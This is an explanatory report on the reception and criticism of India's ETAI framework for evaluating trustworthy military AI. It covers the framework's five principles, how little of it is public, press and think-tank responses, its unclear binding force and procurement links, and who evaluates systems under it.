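# Reception and criticism of India's ETAI framework for trustworthy military AI

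## What is the ETAI framework, and how much of it is public?

Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) is an Indian framework, with companion guidelines, for judging whether AI systems are fit for military use. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the research arm of India's Ministry of Defence, produced it for the armed forces and launched it in New Delhi on 17 October 2024. The framework belongs to the field of AI assurance, which uses testing, documentation and review to give people justified confidence that an AI system works as intended.

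AI is harder to test than other military equipment because nobody writes out the rules by which a modern system works. Engineers show a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit. Nobody can tell from those numbers what it will do with a scene unlike any of the examples. A program that recognises ten thousand tanks in photographs may still miss one under an unfamiliar camouflage net, so a good test result is weaker evidence of reliability in the field than it would be for a rifle. ETAI offers developers and evaluators a common method for dealing with this problem.

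Much of the press coverage and commentary on ETAI is based on one official statement that is less than a page long.

### The launch

General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff and India's most senior military officer, launched ETAI with Samir V. Kamat, the chairman of DRDO. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, issued a statement on the launch, which DRDO (2024) reprinted in its digest of defence news. Chauhan justified the framework by saying that recent conflicts had shown how AI is changing warfare, and that AI systems must work as intended and withstand enemy attack. Kamat argued that reliability and robustness were "no longer optional", because without them missions would fail and unintended consequences would follow. The statement mentions no particular accident or weapon that prompted the work.

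Chauhan congratulated the Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory in Delhi, for developing the framework. DRDO's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, in Bengaluru, may have helped, but the official statement doesn't mention it. The two are separate laboratories with separate directors, as the contact list in DRDO's *Micro Electronic Devices, Computational Systems & Cyber Security (MCC)* shows. They belong to the same cluster of laboratories, whose director general, Suma Varughese, also spoke at the launch.

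The Scientific Analysis Group works on cryptology (the making and breaking of codes) and information security, and part of its mission is to build tools for analysing security and IT products, according to DRDO's *Scientific Analysis Group (SAG)*. That may be why Chauhan mentioned enemy attack so early in his remarks, though this is a guess. In November 2024 the laboratory signed a five-year research agreement with the National Institute of Technology, Delhi. The joint topics include AI and machine learning, network security, quantum computing and blockchain, according to DRDO's December newsletter (DRDO, 2024).

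### The five principles

ETAI has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The launch statement lists them but does not define them. The meanings below are the usual ones in AI assurance, and the examples are not taken from ETAI.

A *reliable* system performs consistently under the conditions its designers planned for, and a *robust* one keeps performing when conditions turn bad. For example, vehicle-spotting drone software trained on footage of the Rajasthan desert is reliable if it finds trucks there day after day, and robust if it still finds them in the snow of Ladakh or through smoke.

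*Safety* concerns the harm a system might do by accident, while *security* concerns what an enemy might do to it or through it. A driverless supply lorry is safe if it stops when a camera fails, and secure if an enemy can't install a false software update on it or steer it off the road with forged position signals.

*Transparency* means that the people who use or review a system can find out what it did and why. If an intelligence tool marks a building as a probable command post, the analyst should be able to see which images led to that answer and how uncertain it is, and an inquiry should be able to find a record of it months later. This doesn't commit the ministry to openness towards the public, so a framework could require transparency of AI systems and remain unpublished without contradiction.

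*Fairness* means that a system doesn't treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. A face-recognition gate at a base would be unfair if it kept stopping soldiers from one region because its developers had few photographs of people from there, even if its average accuracy were high. *Privacy* means protecting personal data. A program that predicts which soldiers will fall ill at high altitude has to be trained on medical records, but nobody who queries it should be able to work out what is in a particular soldier's file.

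In a passage on Indian military AI, the law firm JSA shortens the names of ETAI's five pillars to reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. This leaves out robustness and security, the two terms that most directly address the threat from a hostile opponent.

The principles can also conflict. A detailed log of everything an intelligence tool did helps a later inquiry, but it would also be valuable to a spy. Checking a face-recognition gate for fairness requires data on who belongs to which group, but privacy is a reason not to collect that data. Any working version of ETAI needs a way to settle such conflicts, and the launch statement doesn't provide one.

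### Criteria, measures and risk

The framework breaks the five principles down into criteria that an evaluator checks. The guidelines contain specific measures for meeting those criteria at points along the "AI pipeline", which normally means the stages from data collection through training and testing to use in the field.

In the drone example, again with invented details, a criterion for the principle of robustness might be that the software still finds most vehicles when snow covers part of the scene. As measures to meet it, developers might collect winter footage, train on some of it, keep the rest for testing, and repeat the test after every software update. Developers would use the guidelines to learn what to do, and evaluators would use the framework to decide whether the developers had done enough. The ministry offers the framework and guidelines to both groups, so this division is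 probably not strict.

Before the criterion can be used as a test, somebody still has to replace "most vehicles" with a number, choose the footage, and decide what happens to a system that falls just short.

Varughese called ETAI a "risk-based assessment framework". A risk-based approach ordinarily means estimating how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do, then giving the most scrutiny to the failures where the combination is worst. For example, if a program that forecasts demand for spare parts gets one forecast in ten wrong, the usual result is a late delivery. A program that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones might err only once in ten thousand times and still deserve much stricter testing, because a single error could kill a friendly crew.

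Many risk-based schemes sort systems into tiers, with heavier requirements for the higher ones. ETAI may do so, but "risk-based" could also describe a scheme without tiers, in which evaluators list and check the dangers particular to each system. The launch statement doesn't make clear which Varughese meant, or where an autonomous weapon would fall.

### What outsiders can read

Web searches for the full text of the framework and guidelines found only the launch statement and reprints of it, none of which describes the documents as secret or restricted. Search engines miss some documents indexed on government websites, so DRDO or the ministry may have posted a copy that is hard to find. DRDO may equally have given the text only to the services and their suppliers.

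IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, carried the ministry's account with no link to the framework. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter*, The Pioneer's *CDS launches framework for trustworthy AI in defence* (2024) and the agency report in Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare* add no criterion, threshold or test method to what the ministry had released.

Specialists have also relied on this material. In *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, Gowri (2025) writes that ETAI provides structured criteria for the whole development life cycle. The footnote cites IndiaAI's news item, which leads back to the press release. Gowri may still have seen the framework, since a writer who has seen a restricted document often can't cite it.

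Officials have continued to mention ETAI. In February 2026, Chandrika Kaushik, a director general at DRDO, spoke at an AI summit about the danger of relying on foreign models, as Lokmat Times' *Cannot afford to depend on AI models coming from abroad* (2026) reported. According to Asianet Newsable, Kaushik listed ETAI as the first of two frameworks DRDO had already developed. At the United Nations, India's *UNSG Submission* repeats the five principles without criteria. India's speech there in October 2026, covered in IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026), added no detail.

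The table sets out what the launch statement, still the fullest of these sources, gives an outsider to work with.

| Element | What the launch statement gives |
|---|---|
| Principles | Five names, no definitions |
| Criteria | That a "comprehensive set" exists; none listed |
| Measures for developers | That they exist and apply along the AI pipeline; none listed |
| Risk method | The words "risk-based"; no tiers or scoring |
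| Pass marks | Nothing |
| Test methods and data | Nothing |
| Evaluators | That DRDO will "play a key role" in implementation |
| Systems assessed, and results | Nothing |

### Secrecy and its limits

The natural complaint is that too little is public. From five principles and a promise of criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the criteria are demanding or trivial. A member of parliament can't ask whether a system met the standard without knowing what the standard requires, and academics can't spot weak tests they never see.

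That complaint is an inference from the record. Gowri objects that Indian defence AI governance as a whole lacks enforceable rules, and JSA faults limited coordination and a lack of legal enforceability, but neither complains about how much of ETAI is public. Other critics may well have.

DRDO's own description of the framework gives the complaint some support. Varughese said at the launch that ETAI's principles, criteria and measures are "equally applicable to other sectors". If so, hospitals and railways could use them, but they would need access to the text. Criteria that general are also unlikely to reveal much about weapons such as missiles.

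The argument against publication is that detailed test criteria could help an adversary. The launch statement doesn't contain this argument or any other about publication. Gowri comes close when describing how hard it is to achieve transparency and accountability in defence AI "without compromising information security", but that remark is about regulators in general. The argument is still a serious one. If DRDO published the conditions under which it tests the drone software, and the list included snow, smoke and standard camouflage nets but not painted decoys, an enemy would know to buy painted decoys. A published pass mark would also help an enemy. If software passes by finding nine in ten vehicles at five kilometres, a column commander can plan around that distance. Results for a named system would help even more, because they would show its weaknesses.

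Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule from the Scientific Analysis Group's own discipline of cryptology, answers arguments of this kind. It holds that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who rely on a secret method tend to overrate it, whereas publishing the method lets many people try to break it. The principle applies only partly to AI, because a vision system has nothing quite like a key that its user can quickly change, and an attacker who knows how the system works can often craft images that fool it. The principle is therefore a good reason to publish evaluators' test methods, but not their results.

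Australia has drawn a similar line. Its defence research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Group, has published a report that anyone can download, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. The report arranges the subject under five headings, each with a question, such as who is responsible for the AI and how its actions are recorded. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) notes that the report includes practical tools for managing ethical and legal risk, but that Australia had not adopted an AI governance framework specifically for its defence organisation. The comparison is therefore with a research agency's technical report, not with official policy.

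A later case study, also called *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), applied the Australian method to a named military system, Athena AI. It describes how the developers split their data into separate sets for training, verification and validation, which teams evaluated how people work with the system, and how the developers worked with outside weapons-review specialists on legal risk. Publishing these details lets outsiders learn that the work was done, and roughly what it involved, while revealing very little to an adversary.

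DRDO publishes its procedures when it wants industry to follow them. Its *Policies and Procedures for Transfer of Technologies* (2025) sets out the principles, criteria and steps for passing DRDO's inventions to companies, and describes itself as a transparent guide for everyone involved. Licensing terms are less sensitive than weapons testing, but a start-up that hopes to sell AI to the army needs the evaluation criteria as much as the licensing rules.

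Secrecy is reasonable for a particular system's pass marks, the test data, the list of attacks that evaluators try, and the failures they find. Some of this should also be kept from the developers, who could otherwise tune a system just to pass the test. In some cases even a system's existence is sensitive.

An enemy would probably gain much less from knowing the definitions of the five principles, the general criteria, the number of risk tiers, if there are any, or how systems are assigned to them. The same goes for whether the evaluators are independent of the team that built the system, and whether a failed assessment can stop a deployment. DRDO could also publish a yearly count of assessments, without naming any systems, so that outsiders could see whether anyone is using the framework.

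## How have officials, the press and analysts received it?

Indian officials have praised ETAI, newspapers have reported the praise, and very few analysts have written about the framework at all.

### The October 2024 coverage

The press followed the ministry's launch statement closely, in one case repeating a grammatical error. The statement, which DRDO reprinted, said the framework and guidelines "mark a pivotal role" in India's approach to trustworthy AI. The Pioneer printed the phrase unchanged the next day, while the government portal IndiaAI corrected it to "play a pivotal role". The Statesman's *Chief of Defence Staff emphasises the importance of reliable AI* dropped the phrase and called the documents "crucial".

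Rewording sometimes changed the meaning. Chauhan had spoken of an urgent need to incorporate *trustworthy* AI, but the version The Week published described an urgent need to incorporate AI into military operations. This makes Chauhan sound keener on speed than on testing, although the article's next sentence partly corrects that impression.

Varughese had promised that DRDO would play a key role in implementing the framework. The Pioneer reported this, but The Week and The Statesman left it out. It was probably the statement most worth a follow-up question, because DRDO develops both military AI and the framework for judging it.

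None of these three reports quotes a company that would have to meet the criteria, or an engineer from outside the ministry. The UNI agency report in Central Chronicle at least attributed Chauhan's remarks to "an official statement", so readers could see where they came from. This is normal for same-day stories about a launch. But because the outlets repeat one statement, their coverage amounts to a single source on what the ministry announced, and is no evidence of whether ETAI is any good.

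### What officials have said since

The fullest official comment found since the launch came from Chandrika Kaushik at the AI summit in February 2026. Kaushik described ETAI as a way of building resilience into AI-enabled systems, according to an agency report carried by Asianet Newsable. Kaushik also mentioned another framework, a set of guidelines for validating and verifying AI. In engineering, verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need in real conditions. Drone software could pass verification by finding nine in ten vehicles in the test footage, as specified, but fail validation because soldiers in the field can't act on its answers in time.

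These guidelines may not be new. ETAI includes guidelines, and the ministry called the framework and guidelines a "structured approach". The agency's report uses the same phrase for the validation guidelines. Kaushik may have meant a separate document written after 2024, or may have been counting the two halves of ETAI as two frameworks.

Kaushik also said that DRDO had begun putting AI into "almost every solution" it develops, wherever there is data to analyse, and that AI was moving onto the battlefield. If so, there should by now be many systems to assess under ETAI. The report of his remarks doesn't include the number of systems assessed or an example of one.

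Indian officials at the United Nations have described the framework both as under development and as already developed. *AI in the military domain*, India's 2025 submission to the Secretary-General, says India "is developing a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy AI in the defense sector", although DRDO had launched the framework in 2024. In October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament from the governing party, told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that India "has developed a domestic framework" for this purpose. The quoted remarks don't name ETAI, but the principles IANS listed in its report (reliability, safety and transparency) match ETAI's.

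Officials launched the framework in October 2024, described it as still being developed in 2025, said in February 2026 that it was "already developed", and told the UN the same that October. The 2025 wording conflicts with the other statements. A diplomat may have reused a paragraph from before the launch, although the text is labelled "Updated Version", so there was a chance to correct it. DRDO may have been revising the documents, or may have considered the 2024 text a first edition. The drafters may also have wanted to commit India to less, since other governments are less likely to ask for a copy of something unfinished.

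The later phrase, "has developed", is weak evidence that DRDO had finished the text by 2026, but no evidence that anyone has used it. A ministry can develop a framework and never use it, and Sehrawat is not quoted as saying that this one was "adopted" or "applied".

In its 2025 submission, India offers the five principles as "a foundation for further discussions" on regulating military AI. The offer is modest because the submission doesn't include the criteria.

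### Is it a first?

No official called ETAI a "first" in the published account of the launch, and the newspaper reports of the event don't call it one either. Readers could still easily assume it was, because Varughese described a framework "developed specifically for the defence sector" and India had no well-known earlier framework.

For India, the claim that ETAI is the first framework of its kind is plausible. Before the launch, Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, traced the ministry's work on AI back to a 2018 task force in an article for the foundation. She notes that the task force's report isn't public. It could contain an evaluation scheme that outsiders have never seen, so ETAI is best described as the first such framework the ministry is known to have announced.

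It is wrong as a claim about the world. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, NATO followed with its own in 2021, and Britain's Ministry of Defence published its policy in 2022. *A Review of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and its Applications* (2023) summarises the American principles as responsibility, fairness, transparency, reliability and governance. ETAI also includes fairness, transparency and reliability. It doesn't name responsibility, under which personnel should take care and be accountable, or governance, which includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Its other named principles are privacy, safety and security. Its unpublished criteria may well cover the off switch under safety.

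Australia also moved earlier from listing principles to testing real systems, which is what ETAI is meant for. Its defence science agency had published its method by 2021, when *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* appeared, and the developers of Athena AI had applied it by the following year. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* describes how they fitted the work to the Australian forces' targeting cycle, the sequence of steps by which commanders choose and approve targets. No comparable account of ETAI in use has come to light.

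Coming later is not a defect in the ETAI framework, because DRDO could have learned from all of these documents and improved on them. The official launch statement doesn't mention any foreign model, so it is unknown whether DRDO did learn from them.

### The strongest praise

The most enthusiastic account found is *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Arms Race in South Asia*, published in Global Security Review by Vaibhav Chhimpa, a researcher who used to work with India's Department of Science and Technology. Using ETAI as one of the main examples, Chhimpa argues that India builds ethical safeguards into military AI from the design stage, that this makes deterrence more stable by reducing accidental behaviour, and that the United States should work with India to spread the approach.

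The general argument is reasonable. Careful testing makes an air-defence program less likely to mistake an airliner for a bomber, an error that would endanger both sides in a crisis. That is a reason for a country to want a good framework, but Chhimpa needs to show that India has one, and the specific claims go well beyond what the record supports.

| Chhimpa's claim | What the public record supports |
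|---|---|
| ETAI "enforces" five principles | The ministry wrote that ETAI "focuses on" them, and mentioned no penalty and no power to block a system |
| Its criteria are "rigorous" | The ministry called them "comprehensive"; outsiders can't check either word |
| It mandates "continuous validation against evolving threat scenarios" | The launch statement mentions measures along the AI pipeline, with no duty to keep validating |
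| Chauhan stressed resilience against attack | Correct |
| ETAI "prevents mission creep" (the gradual widening of a task) | No official source found makes this claim; Kamat spoke of preventing "mission failures", which is a different matter |
| India's National Strategy for AI "mandates ethical review boards" for dual-use systems | The 2018 strategy was a discussion paper by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and had no power to mandate anything |
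| Civilian channels authorise launches | True of nuclear weapons since 2003, but that arrangement is much older than ETAI |

Some of the dates are also inconsistent. Chhimpa opens with an Indian missile-defence system that intercepted a simulated hypersonic threat in 2023, and with American analysts who were surprised by the ethical framework behind it. Chhimpa names neither the system nor the analysts, and DRDO didn't launch ETAI until October 2024. Near the end, Chhimpa looks ahead to a UN meeting in September 2024, a month before the launch that the article has already described. Chhimpa probably meant 2025, since the article also mentions the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Chhimpa suggests that the panel and its companion dialogue could evaluate military AI, but the Assembly confined both to non-military uses.

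Chhimpa also credits proposals to the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, to UNIDIR (the UN's disarmament research institute) and to "Carnegie scholars", but doesn't claim that they endorsed ETAI. As the article presents them, the proposals concern joint verification, bias audits and the certification of algorithms, and none is an assessment of the Indian framework.

The boldest suggestion is that a formal arms-control dialogue should adopt "India's baseline standards". An arms-control agreement needs a text that its parties can read and a way to check compliance. At present other governments could adopt the names of the five principles and little else. If India and Pakistan both promised that their drones were reliable, neither could tell whether the other had kept its word. Arms control also usually limits what states build or how they use it, whereas a reliability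 standard makes weapons work better. Such a standard wouldn't slow an arms race, though it could still reduce accidents, which would be worthwhile.

India's 2025 submission partly supports Chhimpa, because it offers the principles as a starting point for international talks. In the same document, India asks that any regulation respect "national jurisdiction and competence" and apply to the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Chhimpa favours a treaty protocol under which outside experts would review algorithms before deployment. Indian officials would probably resist that as an intrusion, though searches found no public response from them to the article.

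### The view from Pakistan

Yasir Hussain of the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad and Dalir Khan of Abdul Wali Khan University mention ETAI's launch in one sentence of their commentary for the Pakistani newspaper The News. The sentence comes between Chauhan's call to bring AI and quantum technology into electronic warfare and a list of India's plans for facial recognition, autonomous weapons and a military computing cloud. CISS carries the same commentary on its own website.

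Hussain and Khan worry about India's military build-up as a whole, and they neither explain what ETAI is for nor criticise it. They argue that faster, AI-driven decisions could tempt India to adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear weapons when sensors report an incoming attack. That would leave very little time to discover a false alarm. To reduce the danger, they propose better communication between the two countries and agreements on responsible military use of AI.

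A framework for testing reliability is directly relevant to that fear, since a false alarm from a badly tested warning system is just the accident Hussain and Khan describe. Yet they neither welcome ETAI as a small step nor ask India to share it. Still, there is some logic to where they mention it. The ministry presented ETAI as a way to integrate AI into "critical defence operations", and Chauhan called the need urgent. To observers in Islamabad, a tool that gives Indian commanders more confidence in their AI may look like one more reason to expect them to use it. This is an inference from where the paper mentions ETAI, as Hussain and Khan don't make the argument themselves.

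Chhimpa differs from Hussain and Khan more over India than over ETAI, and neither account discusses any of the framework's criteria. Chhimpa trusts Indian institutions and assumes safeguards exist where the record has gaps, while Hussain and Khan distrust Indian intentions and treat the launch as part of India's military build-up.

### The think tanks

Searches found one Indian think-tank paper that discusses ETAI by name, Gowri's for the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies. The law firm JSA has also written about it, mostly favourably. The searches found no assessment of ETAI by name from the Observer Research Foundation, the Takshashila Institution, Carnegie India or the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), nor from any research institute abroad, unless a single sentence by Hussain and Khan counts. Searches miss printed service journals and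 some paywalled articles, so other assessments may exist.

The gap at MP-IDSA is the most surprising, because the Ministry of Defence funds the institute. Takshashila came close to the subject two months after the launch, when Madhavan and Sahu (2024), in *A Survey of Military AI Technologies*, described explainable AI as a core concern for the military, partly because armed forces need to be able to trust their systems. They mention the 75 AI technologies that India's defence minister unveiled in 2022 and reports of more than 140 AI systems on the borders with China and Pakistan, but not ETAI. Their paper is a primer on military AI around the world, and they may have written most of it before October, so the omission doesn't imply a judgement of the framework.

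Carnegie India's *Charting the Global Dialogue on Military AI* (2024) summarises a closed-door discussion among officials, experts and company representatives, held in March 2024, almost seven months before ETAI's launch. It contains the sentence "India needs a domestic policy" on managing AI risk, which is easy to misread as a comment on the framework. The sentence comes from a passage on AI governance in general, and Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so it could not have been meant as criticism or praise of ETAI.

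The meeting's participants concluded that military AI should have a "risk matrix" (typically a grid of likelihood against damage), starting from a minimum threshold of risk. Varughese's "risk-based assessment framework", which DRDO announced later, sounds like an attempt at something similar, but Carnegie India doesn't appear to have published a comparison. Its analyst Charukeshi Bhatt hosted a podcast on military AI, published by the Carnegie Endowment. The podcast's reading list includes the US-led political declaration on military AI and a UN briefing note, but not ETAI.

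The simplest explanation for the silence is that analysts have had little to analyse. Many think tanks reviewed the published American and British policies in a few weeks, but they can't say much about five principles and a press release. Lack of interest is also possible. Either way, their silence shouldn't be counted as approval or criticism.

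## Is it binding, and who checks compliance?

ETAI probably doesn't bind anyone outside DRDO. No known law, published order or contract requires people to follow it, and officials haven't said who would evaluate a system or who could stop one that failed.

### Four ways to bind

A framework can bind people through a statute, a military order, a procurement contract or an organisation's internal practice, and the consequences of ignoring it differ in each case. Suppose a company's drone software fails a test for finding vehicles in snow, and an officer wants to use it in Ladakh anyway. If a statute required a pass, using the software would be illegal and a court could step in. If a military order required it, the officer could face discipline but the company couldn't. If the purchase contract required it, the ministry could reject the software and refuse to pay. If the test were only DRDO's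 internal practice, the officer could ignore the result and launch the drone.

| Route | Who is bound | Public evidence for ETAI |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone the law covers | None found |
| Military order | Service personnel | None found, though an order could be restricted |
| Procurement contract | The supplier | None found, though many contracts are confidential |
| Internal practice | An organisation's own staff, while managers insist on it | Some: DRDO promised to "play a key role" in implementation |

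India is unlikely to pass a statute soon. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas notes in *Bharat for AI* (2026) that India has no general AI law and that a private member's bill on the subject failed. The firm adds that the electronics and IT ministry doesn't want new AI legislation unless it is "absolutely necessary".

A military order is easier to imagine. The Integrated Defence Staff, the joint headquarters of the three services, has written a policy paper on adopting AI. This report relies on a short review of the paper by Bose, a research intern at Security Risks Asia, rather than on the paper itself. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, Bose praises the paper's attention to human oversight and accountability, but finds few details on timelines, budgets or measurable indicators, and asks for clearer governance structures. The review doesn't mention ETAI. A policy paper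 without deadlines or measures also falls short of an order, because nobody could tell when an officer had disobeyed it.

The only evidence of internal practice is one sentence from the launch. It suggests that DRDO meant to use the framework, but it doesn't support Chhimpa's claim that ETAI "enforces" its principles.

### What the critics say about enforcement

Gowri criticises India's defence AI governance as a whole, including ETAI, the procurement rules and two Ministry of Defence bodies. These bodies, the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, guide and support the armed forces' adoption of AI. Gowri finds that this system "lacks explicit, enforceable regulatory mechanisms" and relies on internal practice instead of legislation. Without explicit rules and statutory penalties, Gowri argues, organisations can fail to comply without consequences, so they have less reason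 to comply.

The argument about incentives is plausible, but Gowri doesn't name a developer who ignored ETAI or any other rule, so it is hard to say how much harm the gap has done. Gowri also reports a shortage of money and skilled staff as an obstacle to building AI. The shortage would weaken enforcement too, since a strict law achieves little without people to run the tests.

Gowri's foreign examples are less convincing. Gowri cites the European Union's AI Act, which exempts systems used only for military purposes. Gowri also says Brazil has made independent impact assessments mandatory for high-risk systems, but Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas still described the Brazilian law as a draft in 2026. Gowri concedes that the examples aren't directly about military AI. They show that governments can regulate hospitals and banks, but it is harder for a defence ministry to regulate itself.

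The law firm JSA reaches a similar view, though it is more favourable to India's policies. Zain Pandit, a partner at the firm, has written several articles on military AI, some with colleagues. JSA's summary of one calls India's policies "robust" but attributes poor implementation to limited coordination and a lack of legal enforceability. Another JSA article describes a need to move beyond "agency silos", in which each organisation works on its own.

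If the army and the navy test the same image-recognition program by different methods, a common standard would solve this coordination problem even without legal force, and ETAI could help with that today. Enforcement becomes the problem if both services have the standard but skip the test. To address this, JSA reports, unnamed experts recommend a Defence AI Regulatory Authority and mandatory ethical assessments. They also want to expand AIRAWAT, a government AI supercomputer, for secure military testing. The authority's effectiveness would depend mainly on whom it reported to and whether it could block a deployment.

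*Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making* (Shaw, 2026), the second Indian think-tank paper on ETAI besides Gowri's, criticises the framework directly. Shaw wrote it for CENJOWS, a Delhi think tank with close ties to the Integrated Defence Staff. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over other evidence. Shaw calls ETAI a step forward but "a development framework, not an operational one". In Shaw's reading, it guides DRDO in building a system but gives a major in the field no guidance on when to doubt it. Even if an evaluator rates a surveillance program reliable, a tired operator could still trust it when it is wrong.

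The framework's text isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm that it has this gap. If Shaw is right, making ETAI compulsory for developers would not address the users' half of the problem, which Shaw argues the law makes worse. Indian military law doesn't clearly define who is liable for an AI error, so a commander who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong may look more blameworthy than one who followed it. Shaw therefore wants legal protection for commanders who reasonably override an AI recommendation.

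### Secure networks, untested models

The firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas makes a narrower complaint in a chapter on generative AI, that the binding rules India already has on defence AI are mostly about cybersecurity. The Ministry of Defence's 2019 cyber policy requires defence bodies to appoint information security chiefs and sets rules for air gaps, the physical separation of a network from the internet. A security manual for licensed defence companies requires them to detect intrusions and connect to the ministry's monitoring centre. AI services must also run from data centres in India.

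None of this shows whether the model gives good answers. A language model on a perfectly isolated network can still produce a confidently worded intelligence summary about an enemy brigade that doesn't exist. The firm contrasts India with the United States and Britain, whose published defence strategies call for testing throughout a system's life. It proposes benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on international humanitarian law, Indian law, and accuracy and bias. It also warns that benchmarks can't replace attempts to break the finished system, because a developer can tune a model to the test.

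The chapter never mentions ETAI, which is a serious omission because the framework's first principle is reliability and robustness, the very thing the firm says Indian rules neglect. The firm may not have known of ETAI, or may have left it out because the chapter was listing obligations and the firm didn't consider ETAI one. The firm's criticism holds for India's binding rules but is too broad as a description of everything India has produced.

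### Procurement

Contracts are the most practical way to make ETAI binding. India's armed forces buy equipment under the Defence Acquisition Procedure of 2020. In outline, a service states its requirements, the ministry invites bids, the service tests the equipment, and the ministry signs a contract. The service could require bidders' software to meet certain ETAI criteria, then use ETAI as the testing method in the trial.

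The procedure already covers AI. Gowri notes that its April 2024 revision includes AI solutions in the chapter on software-heavy projects, among them projects whose main product is an AI system's output. According to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, the procedure also requires the Integrated Defence Staff to look for places to include AI in military equipment, and classes AI as a field with "significant national security implications". The procedure therefore creates a duty to consider using AI, but neither source describes a matching duty to evaluate it under ETAI.

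The April 2024 revision couldn't have cited ETAI by name, because DRDO launched the framework six months later. The ministry's next obvious chance to cite it was the draft Defence Acquisition Procedure 2026, released for public comment in February 2026. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the draft doesn't explicitly add new trust and safety requirements for AI. The ministry could still add them before the final version. In November 2026, Business Standard's *Buying arms faster* (2026) still described the 2020 procedure as governing purchases, with reform under way.

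An individual tender could mention ETAI even if the general procedure doesn't. Neither Gowri nor the two law firms point to a tender or contract that cites it, but a clause could easily be in the technical annex of a document they had no reason to read.

A contract also needs to cite a stable, versioned text so that both sides know what the supplier has promised. India's Directorate of Standardisation, which Gowri describes, sets common standards for the armed forces and adopts suitable civilian ones from the Bureau of Indian Standards. If the directorate issued ETAI's criteria as a numbered defence standard, a procurement officer could make them compulsory with one line in a contract.

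### The Sarvam agreement

A large AI agreement signed in October 2026 is a test of whether the armed forces treat ETAI as a requirement. Sarvam, an Indian AI company, signed a memorandum of understanding with the Integrated Defence Staff to build AI applications for the army, navy and air force. The agreement runs for five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists research, knowledge management, training and decision support among its areas of work.

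Some of the work may be more dangerous than that list suggests. *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (agency report, Prokerala, 2026) links the agreement to the ministry's priorities for military AI, which include target acquisition and combining data across sensors and weapons. All three services would have access to the same underlying models. Sharing models saves money and spreads lessons quickly, but a flaw in one could appear in an army targeting tool and a navy planning tool around the same time. This is a strong reason to test the models before anyone builds on them.

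The published accounts of the agreement don't mention ETAI, but they include one safeguard, which is that humans will keep oversight of operational decisions. Oversight helps, but it can't replace testing. A person who has ten seconds to review a target will often rely on the software's track record, which provides little basis for a decision if nobody has measured it.

The silence about ETAI is only weak evidence that the agreement leaves it out, because press reports of a signing rarely describe testing clauses. A memorandum of understanding also normally sets out intentions and leaves detailed requirements to later project contracts, so the Integrated Defence Staff may still write ETAI into those contracts.

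Published accounts of the agreement name only Sarvam and the Integrated Defence Staff as parties, so even if DRDO's laboratories routinely apply ETAI, that practice wouldn't automatically extend to this work. The Integrated Defence Staff would have to require it. The staff should at least know about the framework, since it works under the Chief of Defence Staff, whose office launched ETAI two years before the agreement.

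### Who evaluates, and who can refuse?

DRDO develops military AI, wrote the standard for judging it, and has promised to play a key role in applying that standard. This appears to be a conflict of interest. Gowri doesn't raise this objection, which is inferred here from DRDO's roles. There is no evidence that DRDO has approved a bad system.

The Scientific Analysis Group, the DRDO cryptology laboratory that wrote ETAI, is separate from the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, DRDO's main AI developer. The group may even be keen to find faults in the Centre's work, but both answer to the same director general.

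Shaw lists Silent Sentry, a border-surveillance robot, among the centre's products. Shaw imagines it in heavy fog in Kashmir, mistaking a herd of blue sheep for crouching men because its developers trained it on clear-weather data. If an evaluator from the Scientific Analysis Group found such a fault a month before delivery, the report would go up to a director general who was also responsible for delivering the robot on time. The director general might well do the right thing, but a good system of oversight wouldn't depend on it.

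India's military aviation has a similar arrangement with more formal powers. The Centre for Military Airworthiness and Certification, which is part of DRDO, certifies military aircraft, including those DRDO helps to design, so an in-house certifier isn't unusual. But aircraft developers know whose certificate they need, and no official has named an equivalent certifier for AI.

The armed forces probably have the strongest practical veto, because they can decline to buy a system. The army limited its orders of Arjun, a DRDO tank, after years of complaints about its weight and reliability. Soldiers can judge a tank by driving it, but an AI system may perform perfectly in a short trial and still fail in a situation the trial didn't include. The services would therefore need their own specialist evaluators or have to rely on DRDO's.

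The Defence AI Council sits above them. The defence minister chairs it, and its members include the three service chiefs, the defence secretary and the chairman of DRDO, according to Shaw. The minister could overrule DRDO's chairman, so the council has the authority to stop a project. But Shaw describes its job as strategic direction, and such a senior committee is unlikely to read test results for a spare-parts program. The Defence AI Project Agency is more closely involved in projects, but Shaw complains that it tends to count a project as complete when the code works, whether or not operators can use the system safely.

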